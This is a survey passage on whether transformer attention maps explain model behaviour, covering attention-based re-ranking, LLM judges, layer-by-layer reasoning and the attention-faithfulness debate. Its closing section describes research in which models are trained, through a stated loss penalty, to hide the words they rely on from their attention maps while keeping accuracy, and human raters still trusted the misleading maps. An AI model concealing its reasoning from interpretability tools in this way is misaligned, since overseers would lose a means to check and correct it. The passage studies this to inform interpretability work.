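The "N/A" query also shows how much of the attention is unrelated to relevance. An unbiased ranker would treat all documents alike when the query is empty, but documents at the beginning and end of the list got the most attention, and within a document, titles, names and punctuation stood out. Without the subtraction, Llama's average on two of the datasets, SciFact and FiQA, fell from 57.1 to 50.0. An ordinary attention map includes this irrelevant attention. The subtraction can't remove biases that appear only with a real query, such as a bias towards documents that repeat the query's words.

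The results also depend on which tokens the attention comes from. When Chen and colleagues used only the last token of the query, the same average fell to 46.3. In the model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned, by contrast, tokens at the very end of the prompt carried the strongest signal, probably because the model had learned to write the passage number directly after them.

Some cases look more like reasoning than word matching. One FEVER claim is that Krzysztof Kieslowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. The attention score ranks the passage about that film first, with strong attention to the name of its real director, George A. Romero, which doesn't appear in the claim. RankGPT ranks this passage 28th and a passage about one of Kieslowski's films first. Across FEVER, ranking by attention beat RankGPT by 26 points on claims that the evidence contradicts and by 9 points on claims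 that it supports.

A question that needs two passages is closer to a comparison between candidates than the FEVER case, which involves a claim and a single passage. One such question asks for the spouse of an antislavery speaker who published an antislavery newspaper. One passage identifies the publisher as Frederick Douglass, and another identifies Helen Pitts Douglass as his second wife. His name gets above-average attention from the query in both passages, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model combines information across passages. But the scores include only attention from the query to each passage, so they don't show whether the second passage attended to the name in the first. The model may also have learned about the marriage in training.

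### From all heads to a few

Adding up attention across all heads mixes the heads that find relevant text with many that do something else. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore selected only the useful heads in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They took questions with known relevant documents, measured how much attention each head gave from the question to those documents, and kept the heads with the highest averages. Seventy examples were enough to identify these heads. In models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, they kept 16 heads, or 1% to 2% of the total.

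The selected heads did better than all heads together. Averaged over eleven search datasets, the score rose from 48.5 to 49.7 with Llama-3.1 8B and from 47.1 to 50.1 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Rankings written by the larger model scored higher still, at 51.9. The gain from selecting heads was much larger on LongMemEval, a test of finding information in long chat histories. With the larger model, the share of relevant items among the top ten rose from 58.2% to 88.3%, so summing over all heads had hidden much of the signal.

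Zhang and colleagues also switched off their top 32 heads in Llama-3.1 8B, about 3% of the total, which almost destroyed the model's ability to find a short piece of text planted in a long document. Switching off 32 heads that earlier researchers had selected for copying text did much less damage. Only eight heads were in both groups. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because it shows that the model needs these heads for the task. But finding one passage may not require any comparison, and removing a head also removes everything else it does.

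In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that the attention of 16 such heads gives a better ranking score. Their QRRanker, built on a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, placed 56.6% of the relevant passages in the top three, averaged over four datasets. The selected heads scored 50.3% before training, and a pointwise ranker of the same size, trained on the same data, scored 51.6%.

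Li, Li and colleagues say their method uses "holistic information" from the whole shortlist. Its lead over the pointwise ranker is consistent with that, but the two rankers also compute their scores differently, which might explain the lead instead. BlockRank's results show that attention can rank passages well even when the passages can't attend to each other.

There is also a way for the rest of the list to affect an attention score without any change in how the model evaluates a candidate. Because each row of a head's matrix has a fixed sum, a new candidate takes attention away from the others. Within a single row this can't change their order, but averaging over several heads can. Suppose that candidate C takes three quarters of the attention in head 1 and none in head 2:

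| | A in head 1 | B in head 1 | A in head 2 | B in head 2 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| With C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Adding candidate C changes the winner from A to B, although A still gets three times as much attention as B in head 1 and half as much in head 2. The other candidates affect the ranking only through the shared total, so a single reversal like this is weak evidence of relational comparison. The median test is stricter because the model has to choose the right candidate both times.

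Yan and colleagues used the same attention score but computed it from the model's written reasoning instead of the question. In a direct comparison with QRRanker, using trained four-billion-parameter models, this raised the share of relevant passages in the top three from 74.1% to 76.7%, averaged over nine datasets. The gain tended to be larger on datasets with more relevant passages per question, perhaps because the reasoning helps to connect them.

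The model writes its reasoning after it has read all the documents, so it may compare them there. Attention from the reasoning to a document would then partly show which document the reasoning is about. One could look for comparisons in the written reasoning instead of the attention weights. However, Yan and colleagues trained the model's reasoning only to improve the ranking. They warn that it may not be readable to humans and leave open whether it is correct.

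### Attention in judging models

Models that grade or judge texts offer less evidence of this kind. In an early example, Coscia, Holmes and colleagues (2024) developed and tested *iScore*, a visual tool for engineers who build models to grade students' summaries of textbook passages. The user can load several summaries, edit them, watch the scores change and inspect the attention between words in each layer. The grading models read one summary at a time, together with its source, so only the user compares the summaries.

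Three engineers used the tool for a month. The attention views gave them an idea of what the models were attending to, but all three got more help in building trust from a feature that automatically changes a summary and shows how the score responds. With some models, deleting the first sentence lowered the score by up to 90%. This is direct evidence that the score depends on that sentence, whereas strong attention to it would only have suggested so. Coscia and colleagues themselves mention the debate over whether attention weights can explain a model's output.

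In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and Bandyopadhyay writes that a judging model "barely reads the candidate answer".

Low attention to the answer would not be convincing on its own, because an answer can be very short and later tokens can pass its content on to the score position. But the models were also poor judges, and on three of the four benchmarks they judged less accurately than they had answered. A judge that accepts every answer is right as often as the answers are. So if both figures measure accuracy on the same questions, the models would have done better on those three benchmarks by accepting every answer.

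These judges saw one answer at a time, so the study doesn't address whether a judge compares candidates. But it raises doubt about whether the judge of two summaries checks each one against the article before choosing. That would be hard to argue if this judge also gave the article little attention.

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of two answers was better and measured the attention from its verdict to every token of both answers. They averaged this attention over the heads of the last layer and over both orders of the answers. They then used these weights in training, so that the tokens with the most attention counted most when the model learned to prefer the better answer.

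In one of the two models Huang and colleagues used, the first token of an answer received 12.6% of the attention on average and the second only 3.4%. They treated this as an attention sink and replaced the first token's weight with the average for its answer. After this correction, the tokens with the highest average weights included "True", "No", "Neutral" and "Yes". This could be read as evidence that the judge model selectively attends to words that themselves state a verdict.

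Answer length is a simpler explanation. The weights within each answer add up to one, so tokens in short answers get larger weights on average. A typical answer in the training data has more than 200 tokens and an average weight below 0.005, but in an answer of ten tokens the average is 0.1. Words such as "True" and "Neutral" are often the whole reply to a classification question. The token "Ye" had an average weight of 0.82 in rejected answers, which is hard to explain unless it usually makes up most of the answer.

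Training with these attention weights worked better than several existing methods. However, they provide little evidence of why one answer won, because scaling each answer's weights to add up to one removes the difference in total attention between the two. They also exclude any attention from one answer to the other.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's. To separate favouritism from quality, they measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a panel of three strong models chose those same answers. Judges also tended to give more total attention to their own answers, which the researchers suggest may partly explain the bias.

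The extra attention may contribute to a judge's preference for its own text, but it could also be a side effect of whatever causes that preference. In the same study, Chen, Wang and colleagues tested one possible cause more directly by having another model rewrite both answers in the same style. In one comparison, this reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so style must account for some of the bias. The study has no such test for attention. Its attention measurements also show only that one answer receives more attention than the other, not that the model attends from one answer to the other.

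### Predicting the winner and explaining the choice

Attention can help predict which candidate is best. Ranking studies usually test whether it picks out the document that people have labelled as relevant, which may not be the one the model chooses. When Gupta and colleagues trained BlockRank on the attention loss alone, its attention put the relevant passage first for 28.6% of queries, but its written answer was right for only 15.8%. For many queries, then, an attention map would highlight the relevant passage but be a poor explanation of why the model named a different one.

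Even when the attention map matches the model's answer, the attention may come after the choice. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the final colon attends to the relevant passage because the model is about to generate text from it. In their prompts, that text is the passage number, which appears at both the start and end of the passage. Earlier layers may have already selected passage 24, in which case the colon's attention only retrieves its number. Or the colon's attention may determine which passage the model selects. The map would look the same in both cases, but only in the second would it show how the model chose passage 24.

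## Do early and late layers correspond to steps of reasoning?

In Gupta and colleagues' ranking model, attention to the relevant passage became strong only from about layer 8. This may seem to support the common reading of attention maps, which treats successive layers as successive steps of reasoning. On this reading, a model judging two summaries would process each summary in its early layers, compare them with the article and each other in its middle layers, and produce the letter of its answer in its late layers.

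The layers run in a fixed order, since layer 20 works on the output of layer 19 and can't change it. But every layer has the same design, which doesn't assign any layer a particular task. Layer 20 can also use what layer 2 added to the residual stream as directly as what layer 19 added. So whether depth corresponds to steps of reasoning has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models and tasks.

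### Two studies from 2023

This interpretation comes from two studies of models that are now old and small by today's standards. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, in which the prompt shows a few solved examples before the case to be solved. For example, a prompt might contain a review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:", where the model fills in the label.

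Wang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes when the weight changes. The product estimates how much the error would change if the weight dropped to zero, so a large weight that makes no difference to the answer gets a low value. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the links from the example labels back to the preceding text had high values. In the later layers, the links from the final token to the labels dominated. Wang and colleagues proposed that information from the examples first collects at the labels and then passes to the final token.

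To test whether the labels gather information from the earlier text, one experiment set the attention from the labels to that text to zero. This changed the model's answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but made almost no difference in the last five. Isolating random words other than the labels also had little effect.

The evidence for the extraction is weaker. In the deep layers, the model tended to answer with the label that got the most attention from the final token. The AUC-ROC was close to 0.8, so a label the model chose had more attention than one it didn't choose in about 80% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%). But this is only a correlation. As with the colon's attention to passage 24, the final token may attend to "Positive" because the model is already about to write it.

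Wang and colleagues count every layer from about the midpoint onward as deep, so their account has two stages and no middle one. They tested it only on classification, with models of up to six billion parameters.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for reasoning steps in the attention weights. They fine-tuned a 12-layer GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate model for each k from 1 to 8. They took the attention from the last token to each number, averaged it over the heads of each layer and sorted the numbers by size. The attention covered the k smallest numbers in the bottom layers and concentrated on the k-th smallest in the top layers.

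A probe, a simple classifier, was trained to recover the reasoning steps from the attention weights alone. On a scale where 0 is the result for an untrained model and 100 is perfect, it scored 77 to 94 at finding the k smallest numbers and 88 to 98 at picking out the k-th smallest among them. Given only the lower layers, the probe could find the k smallest numbers using the first few, but it couldn't reliably pick out the k-th until layer 10 was included.

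This task does require comparison, because whether a number is exactly the eighth smallest depends on the rest of the list. Finding the eighth smallest of 16 numbers is close to the median test, and the model for k = 8 was right 91% of the time. But the pattern in the bottom layers could arise without comparison. Each model handled only one value of k, so a head that always attends more to numbers below some fixed value would pick out most of the k smallest in a random list.

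Hou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank, but hardly changed when they removed the 40% that focused most on particular positions in the list. The model therefore relies on heads that are sensitive to rank, but the experiment doesn't show that the top layers use the selection made in the bottom ones.

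The same study applied the probe to LLaMA-7B, which had to judge whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. From the model's attention, the probe could identify the useful facts by layer 2 and the next reasoning step in the middle layers. Before probing, however, Hou and colleagues removed 13 of the 32 layers because the model could do the task without them, so these are the middle layers of a shortened model. The probe also found fewer of the useful statements when the prompt contained more useless ones. Its score fell from 45 with four statements to 9 with 24, while the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%.

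*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) reports a closer match between layers and steps. The model it reverse-engineered was trained on a task that involves moving through a tree, and it climbs one level per layer, using heads that each move one level up. But this task repeats one simple operation, which suits a stack of identical layers unusually well, and judging two summaries doesn't have that structure.

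### Where relevance appears in ranking models

In-context re-ranking normally ranks documents by adding up the attention from the query to each document over all layers. In *Where Relevance Emerges*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ranked the documents using one layer at a time. In all five models they tested, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and fell towards the end. The best single layer was more accurate than all layers together.

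They found these peaks on two sets of web searches, then chose four neighbouring layers for each model and tested those layers on nine other datasets. The table gives the best layer, counting from 0, and the average nDCG@10 on the nine datasets.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | All layers | Four selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 16 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
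| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 10 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 18 or 21 | 44.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 18 | 44.7 | 47.1 |

The curve had much the same shape on the reasoning-heavy tasks of the BRIGHT benchmark, except for one about Pony, a rare programming language, where the best layers came earlier. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this task depends more on syntax. The exact peak also varies. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the layer that was best on the web searches averaged 37.3 on the other datasets, below the 41.8 for all layers.

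A peak in the middle fits the idea that middle layers match texts to the query. But the curve measures how well attention agrees with human relevance labels, not when the model makes its choice. Layers below layer 18 may do most of the matching before it becomes visible in layer 18's attention. The decline in late layers is also ambiguous, because once information from a document has reached the end of the prompt, later layers can process it there without attending to the document again.

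*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the signal down to individual heads. The researchers gave each model 1,000 search questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 similar but wrong ones. For every head, they computed a softmax over the attention that the passages received and used the relevant passage's share as the head's score. A head scores high only if it attends to the relevant passage and ignores the wrong ones. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads, less than 1% of the total, and called them CoRe heads.

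On 15 search datasets, the eight CoRe heads averaged 52.1 with Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 50.2 for all heads and 51.3 for eight heads selected only for their attention to the relevant passage. Their lead was larger with Qwen3 4B (52.4 against 49.2 and 48.6). The CoRe heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and repeating the selection with questions from other fields produced mostly the same heads.

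Tran and colleagues then deleted the last half of the layers from Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Ranking accuracy stayed nearly the same, and memory use fell by about 40%. The stable accuracy follows almost automatically from where the heads are. Later layers can't affect attention in earlier ones, so if all eight heads are in the first half of the model, deleting the second half leaves their attention weights exactly as they were. The result shows that this way of scoring doesn't need the late layers, but a model that answers with a label still needs them because the label's logits come from the output of the last layer.

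### What upper layers need from earlier tokens

Altering the model's internal vectors is a more direct way to find out what the late layers use. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) interfered with the vectors of all tokens before the current one. In some runs, they replaced these earlier vectors with random ones at a chosen layer. In others, they froze the earlier vectors, so that all higher layers attended to the same copies. They also tried skipping attention entirely from a chosen layer upwards. They tested three standard 32-layer language models with six or seven billion parameters, and a fourth model specialised in mathematics.

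When the three standard models had to name a country's capital, freezing the earlier tokens halfway up the layers did not reduce accuracy. Replacing those tokens with random vectors in about the top 30% of the layers did not reduce it either. In lower layers, the same interference often reduced accuracy to chance.

Activation patching copies a model's internal values from one run into another. In one experiment, researchers used it to replace the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" in a prompt asking for the capital of Italy. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap in the lower layers but "Rome" when they made it in the top third, so by then it had already taken the information it used from the word "Italy".

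An attention map of the upper layers can therefore show a lot of attention that doesn't affect the answer. Each row has to add up to one, even if the final token no longer uses any information from the text. If replacing summary A's tokens with random vectors at some depth doesn't change the verdict, a dark cell for A at that depth doesn't mean the model is using A's content.

How far this applies to judging is uncertain, because the upper layers mattered more in some tasks. In single-digit arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of the layers, and skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance wherever the skipping began. When the task was to find an answer in a paragraph, changes in the upper layers again did little harm to Llama2-7B, but Mistral-7B depended on its earlier tokens almost to the last layer. Even freezing those tokens matched its normal performance only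 when the freezing began at layer 30 of 32 or later. Random vectors also clearly harmed the news summaries written by both models. Choosing between two summaries of an article probably has more in common with these reading tasks than with recalling a capital.

In any judge with a separate score position, cross-candidate attention in the last layer can't affect the verdict, however strong it looks on the map. Attention from summary B to summary A changes only the vectors of B's tokens, and that change can reach the score position only through attention in a later layer. If the score position stops using B's tokens after layer 20, cross-candidate attention from layer 20 upwards can't affect the verdict either. This limit doesn't apply to a reward model that reads B's score from B's own last token.

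### Attention to examples with scores

Two studies of prompts that contain scored texts appear to disagree about layer depth. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-32B prompts with five of its earlier attempts at a creative writing task, each labelled with a reward of 1 or 10. They assigned the rewards at random, so a high reward didn't mean a better text. For each attention head, they measured the attention to each attempt, subtracted the attention to it in a prompt where every reward was 1, and correlated the difference with the reward.

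Of the 2,048 heads examined, 597 showed a significant correlation, far more than the roughly 102 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Of the 597 heads, 249 attended more to attempts with a high reward and 348 to attempts with a low one. The correlations could still be weak, though. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is significant but explains less than 1% of the variation in attention.

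Song and colleagues examined only the last 32 of the model's 64 layers. Within that half, significant heads were more common in the earlier layers, with an average of 29.7 per layer in layers 33 to 38 and 12.2 in the six layers nearest the output. Chance would give 3.2 per layer.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, found a peak much closer to the final layer. They gave each of five open models eight earlier outputs with their scores and asked for a better one. Then they correlated each output's score with the attention it received from the newly generated tokens. The correlation was highest at layer 25 of 32, 68 of 80, 22 of 32, 52 of 64 and 29 of 36, or between 69% and 85% of the way up. At these peaks, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.71.

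The outputs appeared in ascending order of score, so the best one was closest to the new text. Models often attend more to nearby text, which could produce such a correlation even if the scores had no effect. On one task, however, the correlation was 0.45 with decimal scores in the prompt and 0.04 without scores. If the order stayed the same, position can't explain that difference.

Kaneko and Baldwin also halved the output of the heads whose attention followed the scores most closely. This weakened the link between an example's score and the change in its probability by 31% to 42%, while halving the output of random heads weakened it by at most 4%. The heads that follow the scores therefore contribute to how the models use them.

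Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They set the vectors of the score tokens to zero in one layer at a time, which had little effect in early layers and the greatest effect near the peak. But erasing a number in an early layer should do at least as much damage as erasing it in a later one, because it leaves the later layers with nothing to use.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Song and colleagues counted heads that respond to reward in either direction, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin's peaks reflect attention that rises with the score. In Qwen3-32B, heads that favoured high rewards outnumbered those that favoured low ones between the 21st and 14th layers from the end, or 69% to 80% of the way up, which is close to Kaneko and Baldwin's peaks. If a layer contains many heads of both kinds, their effects can also cancel in an average. So whether reward tracking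 looks like a middle or a late stage depends partly on whether one counts heads or averages their attention.

Both studies state the scores in the prompt, but a judge model has to determine how good each text is. Neither study shows in which layers that happens.

### Models that write out their reasoning first

Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Each token they write goes through all the layers and can attend to the text before it. If a judge writes that summary B mentions a court ruling and A doesn't, the verdict token can draw on that sentence from its first layer on. The steps of reasoning then follow the order of the sentences and need not correspond to the order of the layers.

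*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. On mathematics problems, the tokens of the final answer gave a substantial share of their attention to the written reasoning and relatively little to the question. The ten heads that attended most to the reasoning were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the Llama-based model.

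A few heads in the earliest layers also ranked high, but only because the reasoning was long. They spread their attention almost evenly over punctuation and other common tokens. As the model wrote its answer, the attention of the middle-layer heads instead moved through the reasoning from beginning to end, often stopping near words such as "wait", where the model starts to check its work.

The diagonal line looks like the model following its own argument, but the model could also be restating it. The final answer in these tasks is a written solution, which may repeat the reasoning steps in the same order. Heads that help to copy or rephrase those steps would produce the same line. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found little overlap with heads already known for copying, which is evidence against simple copying but doesn't rule out paraphrase.

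Patching the vectors of key tokens in the reasoning provided stronger evidence, because it could reverse the final answer. In those cases, the answer depended on the reasoning. A map of a judge's verdict token alone could therefore miss a comparison that the judge made while writing its reasoning.

### From a pattern to a step

Suppose a language model judges two summaries and gives its verdict without writing anything first. Its attention maps show attention from summary B to summary A mainly in the middle layers, and attention from the score position to both summaries mainly in the late layers. To conclude that the model compares the summaries and then decides, one has to infer first that these patterns reflect particular computations at those depths, and then that those computations are steps of reasoning.

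The pattern may come from only a few heads. In Kaneko and Baldwin's models, fewer than 5% of the heads they analysed followed the scores closely. Tran and colleagues ranked documents better with just eight heads than with the whole model's attention. A statement such as "the middle layers compare" may therefore be true of only a few heads in those layers, while many others do something else.

Even a reliable attention pattern doesn't show that the important computation happens in the layer where the pattern appears. When GPT-2's attention concentrates on the k-th smallest number in layer 10, the vectors entering that layer must already contain enough information to single it out, so much of the comparison may have happened in earlier layers. The MLPs also process every token in every layer, and attention maps don't show that processing. The swap of Italy and France shows that a layer can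 attend to a word after it is no longer needed.

The causal mask rules out part of the usual account, in which middle layers compare the two summaries. The tokens of summary A can't attend to summary B, which comes later, so the model can't make the comparison at those tokens.

A computation is a step in an argument only if something later depends on its result. The tree-climbing model meets this condition because each move starts where the previous one ended. The capitals experiment also showed this dependence, since the answer changed to match the country that the researchers patched in. A drop in accuracy after removing a head is weaker evidence, because the head may do a separate job that the model also needs. Circuit studies that describe judging in two stages have to show that the second stage uses the first stage's result.

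Even if a judge were proven to follow this sequence, it might not be making a relational comparison. A judge with separable scoring could read the article and the summaries in its early layers, rate each summary against the article in its middle layers, and choose the higher-rated one in its late layers. Another judge could use its middle layers to re-evaluate summary B in light of summary A. Both would fit "read, match, decide", so the order of the layers wouldn't distinguish them.

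## Does a large attention weight mean that a text influenced the score?

Suppose a language model judging two summaries answers "B", and its score position gives 0.40 of its attention to summary B and 0.10 to summary A. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights like these show that summary B influenced the verdict more than summary A did.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A map that highlights a court ruling in summary B is plausible, because a careful human judge would care about the ruling. But if the model chose B only because B came second, the map isn't faithful. Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that faithfulness doesn't depend on the model being right. An explanation that identifies the true causes of a wrong answer is still faithful.

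### Agreement with other measures of importance

The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A typical model reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a small final network turns the average into an answer. This gives only one set of attention weights per text, so an analyst doesn't have to choose which head or layer to examine.

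Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such models on film reviews, medical records, question answering and other tasks. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure was the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. Another was how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

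Depending on the task, attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Agreement was probably lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information from different words before the attention layer, so the weight on one word belongs to a vector that may reflect the whole text.

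Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 in τ on average. The many irrelevant words in a long text are unlikely to explain this gap, because their arbitrary ranking would lower τ even if the important words matched, but should do so in every comparison.

A harder objection to answer is that agreement between methods is a poor test, because it assumes that one of them is nearly ideal. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) attributes this argument to Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of such methods. Jain and Wallace also warn against treating gradients as the truth. Deleting a word at least directly tests what the model does without it, although the test can miss a word whose information appears elsewhere in the text.

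### Different weights, same output

In their other test, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained model's attention weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the model's original output was 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. The original attention emphasised the word "waste", but shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

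Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output nearly the same. For the film review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output. Many texts in the other tasks also had very different weights that gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the verdict, so a map that highlights either is misleading. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because changing the weights often changed the output, probably because a few words identify the disease.

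Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and run a new search for every text. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model combines them into a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. If three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weighted average is 2 whether all the weight is on the 2 or split equally between the 1 and the 3.

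Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be unique, and that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Jain and Wallace had considered this possibility and held that a model with several good explanations should highlight all of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the tasks needed attention by training models that gave every word the same weight. On a news classification task, this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1), from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that the news task can't settle the dispute.

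They then trained complete models to imitate the original's outputs with different attention weights. They measured the difference between the two models' weights on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. On all four remaining tasks, they found models with an average difference of at least 0.4 and about the same F1 score as the original. On the film reviews, a model with a difference of 0.615 scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, a difference of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690, worse than using equal weights. So whether such alternatives are hard to train depends on the task, but searching for alternative weights separately for each text had exaggerated how easily the weights could change.

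Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it weights from different sources. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
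| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary, since they helped a network that had no part in learning them. This shows that the weights pick out useful words, but not that the original model's answer depended on those weights. The same problem arises in ranking models, where attention can identify the relevant passage even when the model outputs a different one.

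Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, criticise the imitation experiment for requiring a model to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes. This pushes the model towards the same patterns in the data and perhaps towards similar attention. If so, the experiment underestimates how different the attention weights of an equally accurate model could be.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with one text and two possible labels. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method failed to produce different weights. Judging a summary against an article is probably closer to these tasks than to classifying film reviews. The failure is a reason not to generalise from the film reviews, though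 it doesn't prove that no alternative weights exist.

### Deleting what gets the most attention

Serrano and Smith changed the weights in a more limited way. They set a text's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Their models gave each customer review one of five or ten ratings, or each question one of ten topics.

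In the models that attend to whole sentences, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the answer for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. However, several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic, so removing one can leave the answer unchanged even if the model was using it. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one, but the difference was often tiny, even when the largest weight was greater by 0.4.

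Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the answer changed. If attention ranks items by importance, removing the most attended items first should change the answer after few removals. This order took fewer removals than a random order in many cases, but ranking items by gradient often took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found the same contrast between the two kinds of model.

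### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection that nobody would ever see the alternative weights. They trained models whose own attention maps were misleading. For each task, they chose words that the model needed and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention to the chosen words)

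The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. The constant λ controls the strength of the penalty.

One of their models was BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions and bases its answer on a summary token. The penalty applied to attention from this token. The researchers also blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that other words couldn't pass the information on. The table gives BERT's accuracy and its attention to the chosen words averaged over heads, both in percent.

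| Task and chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention | With penalty: accuracy / attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon; gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 / 13.9 | 97.2 / below 0.001 |
| Gender of a person; gender words | 72.8 | 100 / 80.8 | 99.9 / below 0.001 |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence; the whole review | 50.4 | 90.8 / 59.0 | 90.6 / below 0.001 |

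The sentiment task is the clearest case. The model could only guess without the review, yet it was right 90.6% of the time while its map showed almost no attention to the review. Checking each head separately wouldn't have revealed the model's use of the review, because another version of the penalty reduced the largest attention to the review in any head to below 0.001%. The smaller models did worse on this task. The recurrent one's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and that of one without any mixing fell to chance.

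Pruthi and colleagues worked out how the smaller models kept their accuracy on the gender task. The recurrent network passed information from the gender words to neighbouring words before the attention layer. It still answered over 99% of cases correctly when the researchers set the attention to gender words to zero. The network that didn't mix information between words gave the gender words much larger vectors, so a tiny attention weight was enough.

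Three graduate students also looked at 50 examples from each of several models, with words highlighted, and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the misleading maps. They rated the misleading maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). The misleading maps were therefore plausible but not faithful. The exact figures are weaker evidence, because the model would have been right about 93% of the time without gender words, so "no" may have been the correct answer for many individual biographies.

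Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these results don't show that ordinary maps are misleading. But developers sometimes train attention directly for other reasons, as Gupta and colleagues did with BlockRank. Anyone reading a model's attention map therefore needs to know whether training rewarded particular attention patterns.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

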